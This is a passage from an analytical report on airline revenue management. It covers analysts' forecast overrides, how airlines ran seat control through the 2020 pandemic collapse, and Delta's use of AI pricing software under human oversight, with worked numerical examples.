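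*Ordering Behavior in Retail Stores and Implications for Automated Replenishment*, a study of five supermarkets, found that managers consistently changed the orders an automated system recommended. The researchers looked for the causes so that they could improve the system, and an airline can use its analysts' overrides in the same way. Its list of override reasons should separate "I expect more passengers" from "I want higher prices". If analysts make most overrides for the second reason, the airline probably needs to correct its fares or its optimizer.

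Recording the reason for an adjustment also helps the next person who opens the flight. In *Judgmental Adjustments of Previously Adjusted Forecasts*, Önkal, Gönül and Lawrence (2008) gave business students the same share price forecasts but told only some of them that an expert had already adjusted the forecasts. Those students changed the forecast ranges less. A similar label might stop two airline teams from both correcting for the same conference, but it could also make people too willing to accept a colleague's mistake.

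The case for discouraging small changes is that they waste time. The pharmaceutical company spent about 80 hours of staff time a month on 17 forecast meetings, and some of the changes were tiny. But when Fildes and colleagues tested what would have happened if the companies had blocked the smaller half of all changes, accuracy didn't improve overall. Blocking small reductions made the forecasts less accurate, because many of those reductions were in the right direction.

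An airline should set the threshold in money. On the flight in section 3 with fares of $400 and $250, raising expected demand at $400 from 20 to 21 protects one more seat. Even if the analyst is right and there are plenty of $250 customers, the change earns about $6. The same correction could matter more if it applied to every departure on a route for a season, so the software should estimate the total before anyone decides whether the change is worth making.

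None of these studies tested expiry dates, but the argument for them is strong. The forgotten conference adjustment in section 6 cost about $700 on each later flight, and an expiry date would have prevented that at almost no cost. An override for an event should end with the event. An override for a lasting change, such as a new competitor, should be reviewed once the system has had time to learn from new bookings, and should lapse if nobody renews it.

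Finally, an airline should measure each analyst's bias separately for increases and reductions. Fildes and colleagues calculated that the manufacturers should have kept about 45% of each increase and 99% of each reduction. If an analyst with the same record raised a forecast from 20 to 30, the corrected forecast would be 24.5.

On later data, this correction cut the manufacturers' average error on raised forecasts from 42.5% to 32.9%. The system's own forecasts had an average error of 32.3%, so the correction removed most of the error that the adjustments had added. The corrected forecasts had a lower median error than the system's, at 18.9% compared with 21.0%. The researchers warn that automatic corrections can discourage forecasters or lead them to exaggerate their adjustments in anticipation. *Demand Planning for the Digital Supply Chain* describes a method that instead uses people's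 judgement to train the forecasting model, and reports that it was more accurate than letting people adjust the model's forecasts.

The airline can't calculate these percentages from bookings alone, because an override changes what people book. It would need the accuracy measure from section 5 that accounts for which classes were open, and a randomised trial like the one in section 9 to check the effect on revenue.

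Showing analysts their scores may not be enough to change what they do. In an experiment by Lim and O'Connor that Önkal and colleagues describe, graduate students could accept a good statistical forecast or adjust it, and they earned more for greater accuracy. The screen showed what they had earned so far and what they would have earned by leaving every forecast alone. They still kept adjusting the forecasts and earned less as a result. If an analyst's increases lose revenue over several hundred flights, the airline should require a second opinion on the next increase.

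## Running seat control after the 2020 collapse in demand

US airlines carried 3.0 million passengers in April 2020, 96% fewer than in April 2019. It was the lowest monthly total since records began in 1974, according to the Bureau of Transportation Statistics' *Preliminary Air Traffic Data, April 2020* (2020). Airlines worldwide cut capacity by 87% that month and still filled only 36.6% of the seats they flew (IATA, 2020). In North America they filled 15% (ATC News, 2020).

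Demand recovered slowly. In early January 2021, US passenger volumes were 52% below their pre-pandemic level and departures 37% below. Domestic flights were 61% full on average, compared with 85% a year earlier, according to INFORMS's *Airline response to COVID-19* (2021).

The fall was also uneven, so halving every forecast would have left almost all of them wrong. Dave Bartels, who ran pricing and revenue management at United, said in November 2020 that demand was close to normal in some markets and booking periods and massively down in many others. Aviation Week's *Crisis Changes Airline Booking Trends; Pent-Up Demand Awaits Opportunities To Travel* quotes him calling historical data "pretty useless".

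### How the forecasts failed

Revenue management systems rely on booking curves, which show how a flight's bookings usually build up before departure. The curves changed shape several times. Slides by Garrow (2022), in *Innovations in Airline Revenue Management Since 2020*, put the typical lead time at 80 days when the pandemic began and 30 days when few people were flying. INFORMS gives about 10 days for the end of 2020. These figures probably cover different airlines and periods, but both sources show that people were booking much later.

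Suppose a flight normally has 40 bookings four weeks before departure and gains another 40 by departure. In late 2020 it has 4 bookings at that point, and 20 people will eventually fly. The pickup method adds the usual 40 and forecasts 44 passengers. The booking curve method doubles the 4 bookings, because half the passengers have normally booked by then, and forecasts 8. In 2019 both methods would have forecast 80.

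Cancelled flights left gaps in the booking history. If the system counts a cancelled flight as having no demand, its forecast for the same week next year will be too low. If it skips the flight, it has no data from that flight for that week. When the airline moves passengers to another departure, their bookings can also look like a late surge in demand for the new flight.

No-show rates also jumped. Garrow, in *The First 100 Days*, reports that American Airlines had to account for abnormally high no-show rates in the program it built to choose which flights to cancel. Suppose a 100-seat flight normally sells 106 tickets because 6% of passengers don't turn up. If 20% don't turn up, only 85 people travel. But if the system adopts the 20% rate and sells 125 tickets, and the rate then returns to 6%, about 117 people will arrive for 100 seats. The error matters only on flights that sell out, but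 airlines that blocked middle seats or combined flights had fewer spare seats to absorb it.

Schedules kept changing too. Vinod's *Airline revenue planning and the COVID-19 pandemic* compares the December capacity of eight US airlines with what they had published in September. On average, they kept 98.5% of the published capacity in 2019 but only 55.5% in 2020, when United kept 47%. Eric Ruhlin, who managed revenue decision support at United, said the airline had to leave its schedule on sale while it worked out how many flights it could operate, and then cut the schedule.

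Booking limits that suit two half-empty flights can be wrong if the airline later combines them. Suppose two 100-seat flights each expect 45 customers at $150, who book early, and 10 at $400, who book late. Each flight has room for everyone, so the airline has no reason to limit the cheap fare. If it cancels one flight after selling all the cheap tickets, the other has 90 passengers at $150 and room for only 10 of the 20 customers who would pay $400, so it earns $17,500. If the airline had expected to combine the flights and sold only 80 cheap tickets, it would have earned $20,000.

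### Empty seats and the cheapest fare

Protecting seats for later buyers is worth little when the flight will leave half empty. On the three-fare flight in section 3, EMSRb allowed up to 50 sales at $150. If only 30 people want to fly, sales never reach that limit, so the $150 class stays open until departure and all 30 can buy the cheapest ticket. Under network control, the bid price falls to zero, which also keeps the cheapest class open.

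The airline can still lose money through buy-down. If those 30 people had to travel and would have paid $250, opening the $150 class reduces revenue from $7,500 to $4,500. The lower fare would have to attract 20 more passengers to make up the difference, which was unlikely where governments had closed borders or told people to stay at home. Guerrini, McCaleb and colleagues, writing for the Boston Consulting Group, warned that the algorithms tended to cut prices when demand fell, which was fruitless with "no demand to stimulate". Belobaba told an industry panel in October 2020 that estimating how customers respond to price had become much more important.

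It had become harder to estimate how much passengers would pay. Airlines had traditionally treated a late booking as a sign of a business traveller who would pay more, but holidaymakers were booking late too. Nearly all tickets had become refundable, so refund conditions no longer separated the two groups. Alex Matson of Alaska Airlines also described leisure passengers who cared less about price than usual because they had saved up travel credits and paid leave.

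A system still forecasting from pre-collapse demand could make the opposite mistake. It would close the cheap classes to save seats for the usual business travellers, and turn away customers from a nearly empty aircraft. But if the few remaining customers had to travel anyway, keeping the $150 class closed might have raised revenue. An airline therefore had to know why people were still flying to tell whether its system was offering too few cheap seats or too many.

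### What United, KLM and Air Canada did

Much of the evidence about airlines' emergency procedures comes from conferences of AGIFORS, an association of airline operations researchers. Its October 2020 panels included 11 airlines, according to *How COVID-19 is impacting and reshaping the airline industry* (Garrow and Lurkin, 2021). Speakers described their own airlines' decisions but usually gave no results.

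United gave more of the work to analysts. Ruhlin told the conference that, for the moment, "our analysts can do a better job than the system". He explained, as quoted in *Q. Can we manage demand in COVID-19 world?* (Yeoman, 2021), that the system had no data on case numbers, travel restrictions or the uncertainty in United's own schedule. Passengers and governments also behaved differently in each new wave of infections, so what the system learned from one wave was of little use in the next.

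United Airlines' slides summarise the early months as "Excess capacity – 'turn off' the forecasts". According to the same slides, the company still "leaned hard" on existing system features, which apparently included blended forecasts and a measure of forecast accuracy. It seems to have wanted more passenger types, forecasts that start from total demand and work down to individual flights, and, jokingly, "clairvoyance".

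KLM vice president Sander Stomph said the airline had to rethink how it looked at bookings. The old demand curves no longer applied, and the machine learning programs forecast badly because their training data came "from a different era". More computing power would not have fixed this, because bookings from 2019 contained no examples of customers choosing between flights that a government might ban the following week.

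Air Canada entered its no-show forecasts by hand and developed a test for when to return to historical data. It also had a machine learning program that made its own demand forecasts, compared them with those in the revenue management system, and recommended adjustments to analysts where the differences were largest. For example, it might recommend raising the forecast for Monday flights two to three weeks away. The analyst could accept, change or ignore the recommendation.

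*Airline OR Innovations Soar During COVID-19 Recovery* (Garrow, Lurkin and Marla, 2022) reports that the program improved accuracy by more than 25% on average across 60 routes, but that result came from pre-pandemic data. During the crisis, Air Canada added artificial data for different levels of recovery to see how much the forecasts would change.

Analysts could not have taken over every decision. The airline in section 1 with six million booking limits would still have had about 3.8 million after cutting 37% of its departures. Analysts managing such a network by hand mostly make broad changes, such as scaling the forecast for a whole region or setting a minimum fare on every flight to one country.

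### Forecasting without a reliable past

Airlines could keep their old data, discard some of it, or look for other data, and each choice could produce a very different forecast. For example, a flight might have carried 70 passengers in June 2019 and 80 in July 2019, but only 10 in July 2020. By June 2021 it is back to 50, and the airline needs a forecast for July.

| Method | July 2021 forecast | Main risk |
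|---|---|---|
| Freeze the history before the crisis, or exclude the crisis | 80 | Demand may not be back to normal |
| Use only last month | 50 | Misses the usual summer rise |
| Average the last two Julys | 45 | Treats lockdown as an ordinary summer |
| Copy a similar market that is back to 90% of normal | 72 | The two markets may recover differently |
| Raise June's figure by 20% because searches rose 20% | 60 | Searches may not become bookings |

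Amadeus, which sells revenue management systems to airlines, froze the booking history used for forecasting so that cancelled flights and unusual bookings wouldn't distort it. The forecasts stayed stable, and analysts adjusted them for current conditions. This preserves a usable starting point for the recovery, but until demand recovers, the airline depends on analysts to correct the forecasts for nearly every market.

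An airline that shortens the history may instead forecast too little demand. PROS's *COVID Task Force 2* says the company's forecasting program generally adapts to new conditions in 8 to 16 weeks, and that airlines can make it adapt faster. But the program would then also treat the empty aircraft of spring 2020 as part of the normal seasonal pattern and underestimate demand for the following spring. Even eight weeks could be too slow if travel rules changed every month.

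PROS instead recommended excluding lockdown bookings from the history. Airlines had to specify which dates and routes to exclude before the program added the latest bookings to its summary of past demand, typically every seven days. An airline that missed the deadline could rebuild the forecasts for a few important routes or restart the whole program, which took a long time. PROS suggested that accepting some bad data might be more practical.

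Car rental companies, which used simpler PROS software, marked one week of the lockdown as a holiday as a workaround, so that the program would forecast it separately from ordinary weeks. They could then repeat the holiday every week until the lockdown ended.

Someone still has to decide when the crisis is over. Lockdown bookings will distort future forecasts if the airline excludes too little data, but excluding too much discards the first evidence of how customers behave after reopening. The consultancy ZS argued in *Adjusting revenue management strategies during the travel industry’s recovery* that weak periods from earlier years, which airlines had removed as outliers, might now be useful.

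ZS also recommended using markets that reopened earlier as a guide. If demand in one market took three months to recover, analysts could apply the same timing to another. But this could easily mislead them if the markets differed. In 2021, US airlines had a large domestic market, while Finnair relied on passengers travelling between Europe and Asia, where borders were mostly still closed.

#### Searches and other new data

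Online searches could indicate demand for travel before people bought tickets. Alaska Airlines found that searches for "vaccine appointment" helped predict bookings a week later. Lucio Bustillo of Air Canada said bookings often rose a week or two after searches did. Other airlines tried using vaccination rates, infection numbers, or counts of passengers at airport security.

Sabre, another software vendor, tested search data on the 250 largest markets in North America. Garrow and colleagues report that adding searches for air itineraries to past bookings reduced the average forecast error from 17.7% to 6.3%. But these forecasts predicted the total number of travellers in a market. To set a booking limit, an airline also needs to know which flight those travellers will choose and what they will pay.

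New data sources can also conflict. Mirco Bharpalani of Lufthansa said that in such cases "someone has to make up his mind". An analyst might know that searches rose because a government had announced new quarantine rules and people wanted to change their flights, but a forecasting program could count those searches as new demand.

#### Setting fares by hand

An airline could also ignore the forecasts and set its lowest fares by hand. This would let it respond quickly to a border closure, but Guerrini and colleagues warned that analysts often favour filling seats over earning revenue. If competing airlines all cut fares for the same few passengers, they could all earn less. The consultants, whose firm sells help with such changes, recommended setting pricing rules for the crisis and criteria for overriding the system, then recalibrating the system instead of running it by hand indefinitely.

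Ben Vinod, then chief scientist at Sabre, proposed relying less on forecasts. In *An approach to adaptive robust revenue management with continuous demand management* (Vinod, 2021), the airline monitors measures such as revenue, market share and empty seats, and changes fares, booking limits or capacity when any of these measures misses its target. It starts with the worst-performing groups of markets instead of reviewing flights one by one. The aim is to minimise the largest regret, the most revenue the airline could lose by choosing wrongly, even if that means giving up some expected revenue.

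For example, suppose an airline doesn't know whether its customers have to travel or whether cheap fares would attract new ones:

| Lowest fare | Revenue if customers have to travel | Revenue if cheap fares attract many more | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| $250 | $7,500 (30 passengers) | $10,000 (40) | $3,500 |
| $200 | $6,600 (33) | $12,000 (60) | $1,500 |
| $150 | $5,250 (35) | $13,500 (90) | $2,250 |

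If both possibilities are equally likely, $150 earns the most on average, at $9,375. But $200 earns only $75 less on average and reduces the largest regret by $750, so it may be the better choice for an airline short of cash, especially if the equal odds are only a guess.

Vinod's method still requires airlines to estimate demand. One of his warning signs is the share of customers turned away in each fare class, which should be highest in the cheapest class. To calculate it, airlines have to unconstrain their bookings, which means estimating how many they would have received without booking limits, and in 2020 they had little reliable data for that. Vinod acknowledges that airlines would need to try the approach to find out how much it was worth.

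### Could the systems have adapted by themselves?

Amadeus argued that systems could learn from live bookings on flights that had not yet left, so they didn't have to start again from nothing. It already used these bookings to adjust its forecasts for individual departures. During the pandemic, it developed Active Forecast Adjustment, which used them to adjust the forecasts for every departure in a market at once.

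The method treats some parts of the forecast as resilient and others as volatile. Thomas Fiig, whose work on fare adjustment appears in section 5, developed the idea with Wittman. They expected season and day of the week to affect demand much as before, so the program kept those patterns from the pre-collapse data. It used live bookings to estimate how many customers there would be, when they would book, and what they would pay.

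In the July example, June's 50 passengers are 71% of the 70 who flew in June 2019. Applying the same percentage to the 80 passengers of July 2019 gives a forecast of 57. This forecast reflects the usual summer rise and the lower demand, and the airline doesn't have to assume that another market is recovering at the same pace. The method also needs only a few months of live bookings, because it takes the seasonal pattern from 2019.

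The method could still fail if a pattern assumed to be resilient changed. When the UK put the Canary Islands back on its list of approved destinations, Ryanair's bookings there jumped from 2,000 to 28,000 a day for reasons unrelated to the time of year. The program could adjust once the bookings arrived, but an analyst who had read the announcement could raise fares before the cheap seats sold out.

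The Scandinavian airline SAS tested the method and, in an article published by Amadeus, claimed a 30% improvement in forecast accuracy over its "COVID-19 baseline". That baseline was probably very poor. If accuracy means average error and the old forecast was off by 50 passengers on average, a 30% improvement still leaves it off by 35. SAS expected the gain to settle at 10–15%, worth about 1% of revenue.

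The revenue gain is an estimate that was probably not measured on SAS flights. Amadeus has elsewhere used the same rule, that 10% better accuracy can add 1% to revenue, citing a simulation study by Fiig, Weatherford and Wittman. That study found that a 10% error in estimating customers' price sensitivity could cost up to about 1% of revenue. Neither the simulation nor the SAS article compares the new method with analysts running the same flights by hand.

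Vendors had an interest in showing that software could cope, and newer vendors had an interest in saying that older software couldn't. In Travel Weekly's *Pandemic prompts airline revenue management shake-up*, FLYR's founder said the company had signed five of its seven airline clients in the previous six months. A consultant quoted in the article compared adapting a 20-year-old system to "turning a battleship", while PROS replied that it had added Covid closures and more search data to its forecasts. The new contracts show that airlines were willing to switch, but not whether the new systems earned more.

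### Did manual control earn more?

None of these airlines, vendors or conference reports measured whether manual control earned more revenue than the system would have. Ruhlin presented United's view as a belief. His reasons are plausible, because analysts had information about border closures and infection numbers that the system lacked, but an analyst who knows about a closure may still not know how many people will fly or what they will pay.

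Airlines couldn't learn much by comparing revenue with 2019, or even with the previous month, because restrictions and schedules changed too quickly. A live trial like Iberia's would have been difficult with few staff and a schedule that might shrink by half, and managers short of cash had more urgent work.

Analysts could probably beat a system whose forecasts were still based on 2019 demand, but so could a simple program that kept every fare above a fixed minimum. To show that human judgement was worth paying for, an airline would have had to compare its analysts with a program like that, or with one that adapted to live bookings.

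### When to return control to the system

Air Canada's test for no-shows was whether forecasts based on historical data had become consistent and stable. Richard Cleaz-Savoyen, its director of revenue optimization, said the airline planned to use a similar test for demand, one market at a time. The published accounts give no numerical thresholds.

No-shows were a sensible place to start because the airline knows exactly how many passengers failed to turn up, so it can check its no-show forecast after every flight. Demand forecasts are harder to check (see section 5).

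The airline should require the system's forecasts to be accurate as well as stable. If the system forecasts 8% no-shows every week and 15% of passengers don't show up, the forecast is stable but wrong. The system should also be at least as accurate as the analysts are for the same flights. The airline can keep producing both sets of forecasts for several weeks and use only the analysts' until the system meets these requirements.

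Returning markets to automated control one at a time suited the uneven recovery. In early September 2021, US domestic travel was 17% below its pre-pandemic level and international travel 43% below. Amadeus recommended forecasting demand for whole countries first, because there were too few passengers to forecast it for each pair of cities. Airlines could return to more detailed forecasts as traffic grew, and Amadeus expected manual work to fall once demand had stabilised.

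Airlines needed to check old overrides before the system took over again. For example, an analyst might have raised the forecast in 2019 for an annual trade fair that organisers cancelled in 2020 but planned to bring back in 2022. ZS suggested testing the removal of such adjustments on a copy of the system and planning when to restore them. Airlines should do the same for emergency changes, such as a 70% cut in a route's forecast, which would leave too many cheap seats on sale if it were still in place when passengers returned.

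An airline also needed a rule for when to return a market from automated control to analysts. Growth in US ticket sales slowed after mid-July 2021 as infections rose again, only weeks after Delta had said domestic leisure travel was fully recovered, so a forecast that passed the test in June could fail it by August. The airline could give analysts control whenever forecast errors exceeded an agreed level for two weeks, or immediately if a government closed a border.

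## How people and systems share the work since the recovery

In July 2025, nearly five years after United said its analysts were doing better than its system, Delta described a shift toward automation. Its president, Glen Hauenstein, told investors that AI determined about 3% of the airline's prices and that he wanted 20% by the end of the year, according to Fortune's *Delta moves toward eliminating set prices in favor of AI that determines* (2025). Later that month, Delta (2025) told three US senators that the AI was "a decision-support tool" whose recommendations its analysts "oversee and fine-tune".

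Both descriptions could be accurate, because people use the word automation for several kinds of decision:

- *Recommending a price.* Software proposes a change, and nothing happens until a person accepts it. Air Canada's program in section 11 recommended forecast adjustments this way.
- *Publishing a price unless someone stops it.* The change goes on sale by itself, and an analyst can reverse it afterwards. Airlines have handled most booking limits like this since the 1980s.
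- *Choosing the objective.* Someone decides whether the airline wants the most revenue this month, fuller aircraft or a larger market share, and how far prices may move to get it.

Delta has given software more of the recommending, and possibly some of the publishing, while its managers still choose the objective.

### From a list of fares to a computed price

Under *continuous pricing*, the airline calculates a price within a range instead of opening and closing listed fares, so it can charge $325 even if the only listed fares are $250 and $400.

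Suppose a flight has 50 seats left, and each seat not sold today will bring in $150 later on average. This $150 is the value of keeping a seat, called the bid price, b. If today's price is p, then 100 − p/5 people will buy. The airline wants to maximize (p − b) × (100 − p/5), which is largest at p = 250 + b/2, or $325.

| Price today | Buyers | Revenue today | Later value of unsold seats | Total |
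|---|---|---|---|---|
| $250 | 50 | $12,500 | $0 | $12,500 |
| $325 | 35 | $11,375 | $2,250 | $13,625 |
| $400 | 20 | $8,000 | $4,500 | $12,500 |

The computed price earns 9% more than either listed fare, but only because the listed fares are so far apart. The airline could earn the same by filing a $325 fare. In the six-fare example by Fiig and colleagues in section 5, where the fares are $200 apart and customers are less sensitive to price, a computed price would add at most about 1%. An airline that already has many closely spaced fares probably has little to gain from continuous pricing alone. In Long's simulations, competitors could also reverse the first adopter's gain.

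Continuous pricing also means that every small override, even a mistaken one, changes the price customers see. On the flight in section 4 with fares of $150 and $250, raising the bid price from $160 to $240 had no effect on sales. Under the formula above, the same change raises the price from $330 to $370.

The software's mistakes reach the customer too. If it estimates that one buyer drops out for every $7.50 added to the price, when the true figure is $5, it will charge $450. Only ten people will buy, and total revenue will fall to $10,500. An airline with the same wrong estimate and the old list could have charged at most $400, and would have earned $12,500. An analyst can provide the same protection by setting a maximum price.

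A computed price can still be the same for everyone who asks at a given moment. Charging different people different prices is a further step, and it can earn the airline more. If the airline in the example could recognise the 20 people willing to pay at least $400, it would charge them $400 and everyone else $275. Its total would rise to $15,625. Compared with charging everyone $325, ten more people would fly, and those 20 would each pay $75 more.

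### Fetcherr's software at Delta

Delta gets its pricing software from Fetcherr, an Israeli company. The software priced about 1% of Delta's network in November 2024, according to AirlineGeeks' *Delta Expanding Use of AI to Set Ticket Prices*. The following July, Hauenstein put the figure at "about 3% of domestic", with a reminder that the 20% was only a goal, according to One Mile at a Time's *Delta Using AI For Pricing Tickets, To Manipulate Market, Increase Profits*. He didn't say whether he meant flights, fares or revenue. If Delta started with quiet routes, 3% of its flights might bring in much less than 3% of its revenue.

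Accounts also differ on what the software changes. Delta's letter to the senators says it recommends fares, which the airline files publicly through ATPCO several times a day. Xataka's *Las aerolíneas están a un paso de empezar a meter precios dinámicos*, a Spanish report from 2026, says Delta described the software as adjusting how many seats are available at each price, which would be inventory control. The software may do both, since Hauenstein's long-term plan was to merge pricing and inventory control. *Delta Will Use AI To Cut Costs And Set A Different Ticket* (Leff, 2026) calls the result "offer management", in which the airline generates one price for each shopping request. There is good reason to try this, because Hortaçsu and colleagues found that using one optimizer gained much more than correcting either department alone.

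While Delta refiles its fares only a few times a day, it isn't yet computing a new price for every request.

#### Learning from price experiments

Fetcherr's model is a transformer, the type of program behind AI chatbots, but it predicts the next price instead of the next word, according to View from the Wing's *A fare just for you*. Pricing models of this generation use past bookings and also track competitors' fares and capacity in close to real time, according to *Dynamic AI pricing could mean fewer cheap airline seats for travellers*, a 2026 Bloomberg story in The Business Times.

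The software can also run experiments. Hauenstein's example, quoted by PaxEx.Aero, was testing whether Delta could add $20 to the fare on a flight to Tokyo without losing market share and, if so, whether it could add $40. Deliberately varying the price gives an airline better evidence of what customers would pay than the comparisons of past flights in section 5.

Small price effects are hard to detect, however. Suppose the fare to Tokyo is $1,000, one shopper in ten buys, and the aircraft has empty seats. Adding $20 pays off only if more than 9.8% of shoppers still buy. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 10% to 9.8%, the airline would need about 360,000 shoppers at each price. With fewer, it could easily see no decline in market share and still be losing money. The software can pool results from many routes, which is an advantage over an analyst watching one, but only if customers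 on those routes respond to prices in similar ways.

Hauenstein was cautious about this. He described the work as "a heavy testing phase" and said Delta had to give the models many opportunities to produce different results. He also warned of "garbage in, garbage out" and said Delta was limiting how much revenue it put at risk at any one time.

#### Who approves a price

Delta's letter is the best evidence of how it divides the work, but it leaves out most of the details that would show how much authority analysts have:

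| Decision | Who makes it, by Delta's account | What the letter leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Recommending a change | Fetcherr's software, in test markets | How often analysts change or reject its recommendations |
| Putting a price on sale | Analysts oversee the recommendations | Whether a price can go on sale before an analyst sees it |
| Choosing the objective | People, who check that prices fit Delta's business strategy | The target given to the software, and any limits on its prices |

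Analysts probably can't examine every recommendation. Delta told the senators that it has tens of millions of fares on sale. Delta files new fares several times a day. If the software recommended changing 200,000 fares and an analyst spent ten seconds on each, the review would take more than 550 hours. At that scale, analysts would have to approve changes in batches or look only at the unusual ones.

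Both ways of working have drawbacks. Suppose the software makes 10,000 changes a day, 1% are wrong, and analysts have time to check 1,000. If every change needs approval, 9,000 must wait, nearly all of them good. If changes go on sale unless someone stops them, and analysts check a random sample, about 90 of the 100 mistakes reach customers. Analysts can do better by checking the largest price changes on the busiest flights, where a mistake costs the most.

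#### Claims about revenue

Hauenstein said the first results showed "amazingly favorable unit revenues" (revenue per seat flown one mile), but he gave no figure and didn't describe a comparison group. Fetcherr claims a 10% increase in revenue, according to View from the Wing. It also told Bloomberg that, on average, its software raises revenue by filling more seats rather than by charging more.

The two claims are hard to reconcile at an airline whose flights are already busy. An airline that fills 85% of its seats would have to fill 93.5% to earn 10% more at the same average fare, and even more if the extra passengers paid less. Hauenstein's Tokyo example was about raising the fare. Bryan Terry, a consultant quoted in the Bloomberg story, expects airlines to charge more on busy flights and less on quiet ones. The formula for continuous pricing would also do this as the bid price rises and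 falls.

An airline considering the software would need the kind of trial described in section 7 to check either claim.

### The argument over individual prices

Hauenstein wanted more than better fare lists, and told investors that Delta would eventually have a price available "on that flight, on that time, to you, the individual". In a July 2025 letter published by the Office of Senator Warner, Senators Ruben Gallego, Richard Blumenthal and Mark Warner objected that such prices could rise to each customer's "pain point", and raised concerns about privacy. As evidence, they cited an earlier remark by Hauenstein that the technology could predict what people would pay for premium products. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* dates the remark to December 2023.

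Delta replied that it had never used individual prices based on personal data, wasn't testing them and didn't plan to use them. It added that customers could compare fares without signing in and that the software recommended reductions as well as increases. The Office of Congressman Chuy García (2025) later published a letter to Delta complaining that this reply had answered none of the senators' substantive questions.

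Leff makes the more precise criticism that Delta answered a question about its current use of personal data but avoided one about whether it intends to generate an offer for each shopper. He is slightly unfair, since Delta also ruled out any plan to base prices on personal data. But Delta could keep that promise and still base prices on the shopper's device, the sales channel or the time of the search, if it doesn't regard these as personal data. Leff points out that an airline could use such details to estimate what someone will pay without knowing who they are.

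He also argues that competition would protect customers. If one airline charged a desperate traveller too much, another would see the profit and offer a lower fare. This works only if another airline flies the route, has a seat left and can also tell that the traveller is desperate. The traveller has less protection on a route with one nonstop airline, or on the last flight home before a holiday.

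None of the rules Leff describes requires a person to review a fare. The Federal Trade Commission's powers over unfair practices exclude airlines, which fall under the Department of Transportation. In 2014 the department did not treat personalised airline offers as illegal, though it left open whether an airline could base them on income or marital status. Several states have passed laws on personalised pricing, but Leff believes that federal airline law overrides them. The dispute put political pressure on Delta to emphasise its analysts but created no legal duty to employ them.

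### Rising fuel costs in 2026

The next large shock raised airlines' costs. Donastorg (2026) reported in *Delta revenue continues to increase while fuel costs rise* that fuel prices rose during the war in Iran. In July, Delta expected to spend nearly $4 billion more on fuel in 2026 than the year before. By October, Delta (2026) had raised that estimate to $6 billion. But passengers kept buying tickets, and Delta's revenue for the September quarter, excluding items such as refinery sales, grew by about 16% on flat capacity. Unlike in 2020, its booking history was therefore still a reasonable guide to how many people wanted to fly, though a less reliable guide to what they would pay.

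A program that maximises revenue has little reason to raise a fare only because fuel costs more. The aircraft burns almost as much fuel with 149 passengers as with 150, so the best price for the 150th seat hardly changes. The price should rise if seats become scarcer, or if customers will pay more because competitors have raised their fares or left the route.

Both happened in 2026, partly because of managers' decisions. In Delta's *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2026), chief commercial officer Joe Esposito described a "fuel recapture strategy" that began in March. Delta held capacity growth to about 1% in the second quarter. Esposito said other airlines had also raised fares, and that capacity at the cheapest airlines was down by about 30%. Software that tracks competitors could have detected these changes once they happened, and Fetcherr claims that its program immediately repriced flights in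 response to oil prices, cancellations and competitors leaving markets. But managers made the initial decisions to hold back seats and aim for higher fares.

Even a quick decision took months to show up in revenue. April was already 70% booked when the strategy began. If Delta had raised fares by 20% on the remaining 30% of April's seats and lost no customers, April's revenue would have risen by only 6%.

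It is unclear whether Delta's analysts made the increases by filing new fares, raising bid prices or changing the limits on Fetcherr's software. The episode is evidence that people kept control of the airline's commercial aims, but it is very weak evidence about how much they controlled individual prices.

Delta's record revenue can't be credited to AI pricing either. Fares rose across the industry, and the airline was selling more premium seats. Chief executive Ed Bastian told investors in July that AI might need another year or two to have "a meaningful imprint". In August he said on a podcast that AI could help lift Delta's profit margin from 10% to 15%, mostly by cutting costs and partly through better decisions about "how you manage different buckets". Buckets are fare classes, so he was still describing the older kind of seat control as part of Delta's future.

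It is uncertain whether Delta reached 20% by the end of 2025. Hauenstein had told investors that Delta could report back on the actual numbers. In 2026, Xataka and CX Today's *Delta’s AI Ambition Puts Dynamic Pricing Back Under Scrutiny* still cited the old target, and the CX Today article described Delta as experimenting with the software. Delta declined to comment for the Bloomberg story.

### Other airlines and the analyst's job

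Nearly a dozen airlines use Fetcherr's software, including WestJet in Canada and Azul in Brazil, and the Bloomberg story names Virgin Atlantic among the airlines adopting AI pricing. A list of customers shows that airlines are buying these systems, but not how many flights they control or whether analysts must approve the prices. *As US airlines deploy AI pricing tools, start-ups help travellers cash in*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times from autumn 2026, describes more limited use in the United States, where airlines were using AI to monitor competitors' fares but were still testing it for setting their own.

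Analysts have long written simple rules for changing prices, such as Bloomberg's example of raising fares by 20% once a flight is a quarter full. A model that weighs many variables can replace such rules fairly easily, saving the hours that analysts spend maintaining hundreds of them. Delta says its analysts will be able to "focus on high-priority tasks". Leff expects fewer office jobs. He writes that United has acknowledged the same while reducing its management headcount, but he doesn't say whether revenue management analysts were affected.

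Analysts might still have a role in events like the 2026 World Cup. In July, Esposito said the tournament's effect varied from flight to flight. In the later rounds, fans couldn't book until they knew where their team would play, so demand arrived close to departure. An analyst could have prepared weeks ahead by protecting seats to every city that might host a popular team, at the risk of leaving them empty. Software that waited for bookings or searches would have reacted within hours of each result, which may have been good enough. Esposito considered the tournament's effect on the whole quarter small.

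People also still design the products that the software prices. Delta divides its extra-legroom cabin into Basic, Classic and Extra tickets, with more flexibility at higher prices, and in 2026 it began extending these options to its other premium cabins. Jamie Baker, an analyst at JPMorgan, recalled Delta saying that about 90% of its managed corporate customers had barred their staff from buying basic economy tickets. Esposito expected companies to treat the new basic fares similarly, and said Delta wouldn't offer them on every flight. The restrictions on basic tickets keep many business travellers from choosing a cheaper fare, and Delta needs no personal data to enforce them.

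Refund rules affect prices too. Many US airlines dropped their change fees during the pandemic, and start-ups now use AI to watch for fare drops after a customer books and to claim back the difference. One start-up, Junova, monitored 10,000 flights between September 2025 and July 2026 and found that the fare fell at least once on about 22% of them.

Suppose 60 people have paid $250 each for a flight that will leave with empty seats. The airline expects to sell another ten tickets at $250, or 15 if it cuts the price to $200. The cut appears to bring in an extra $500. But if 12 of the earlier customers claim the $50 difference as credit, the airline owes them $600, and the cut loses money if they use the credits for trips they would have paid for anyway. A pricing program that counts only new sales would make this mistake repeatedly, and more frequent price changes would give customers more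 chances to claim.

An airline can include these claims in the program's calculation or make them harder to file. In early October 2026, Alaska Airlines stopped honouring fare drops through customer service. Customers now have to cancel and rebook to get the lower fare. Those with basic economy tickets get only half the price back, as credit, and only if they cancel at least 14 days before departure.
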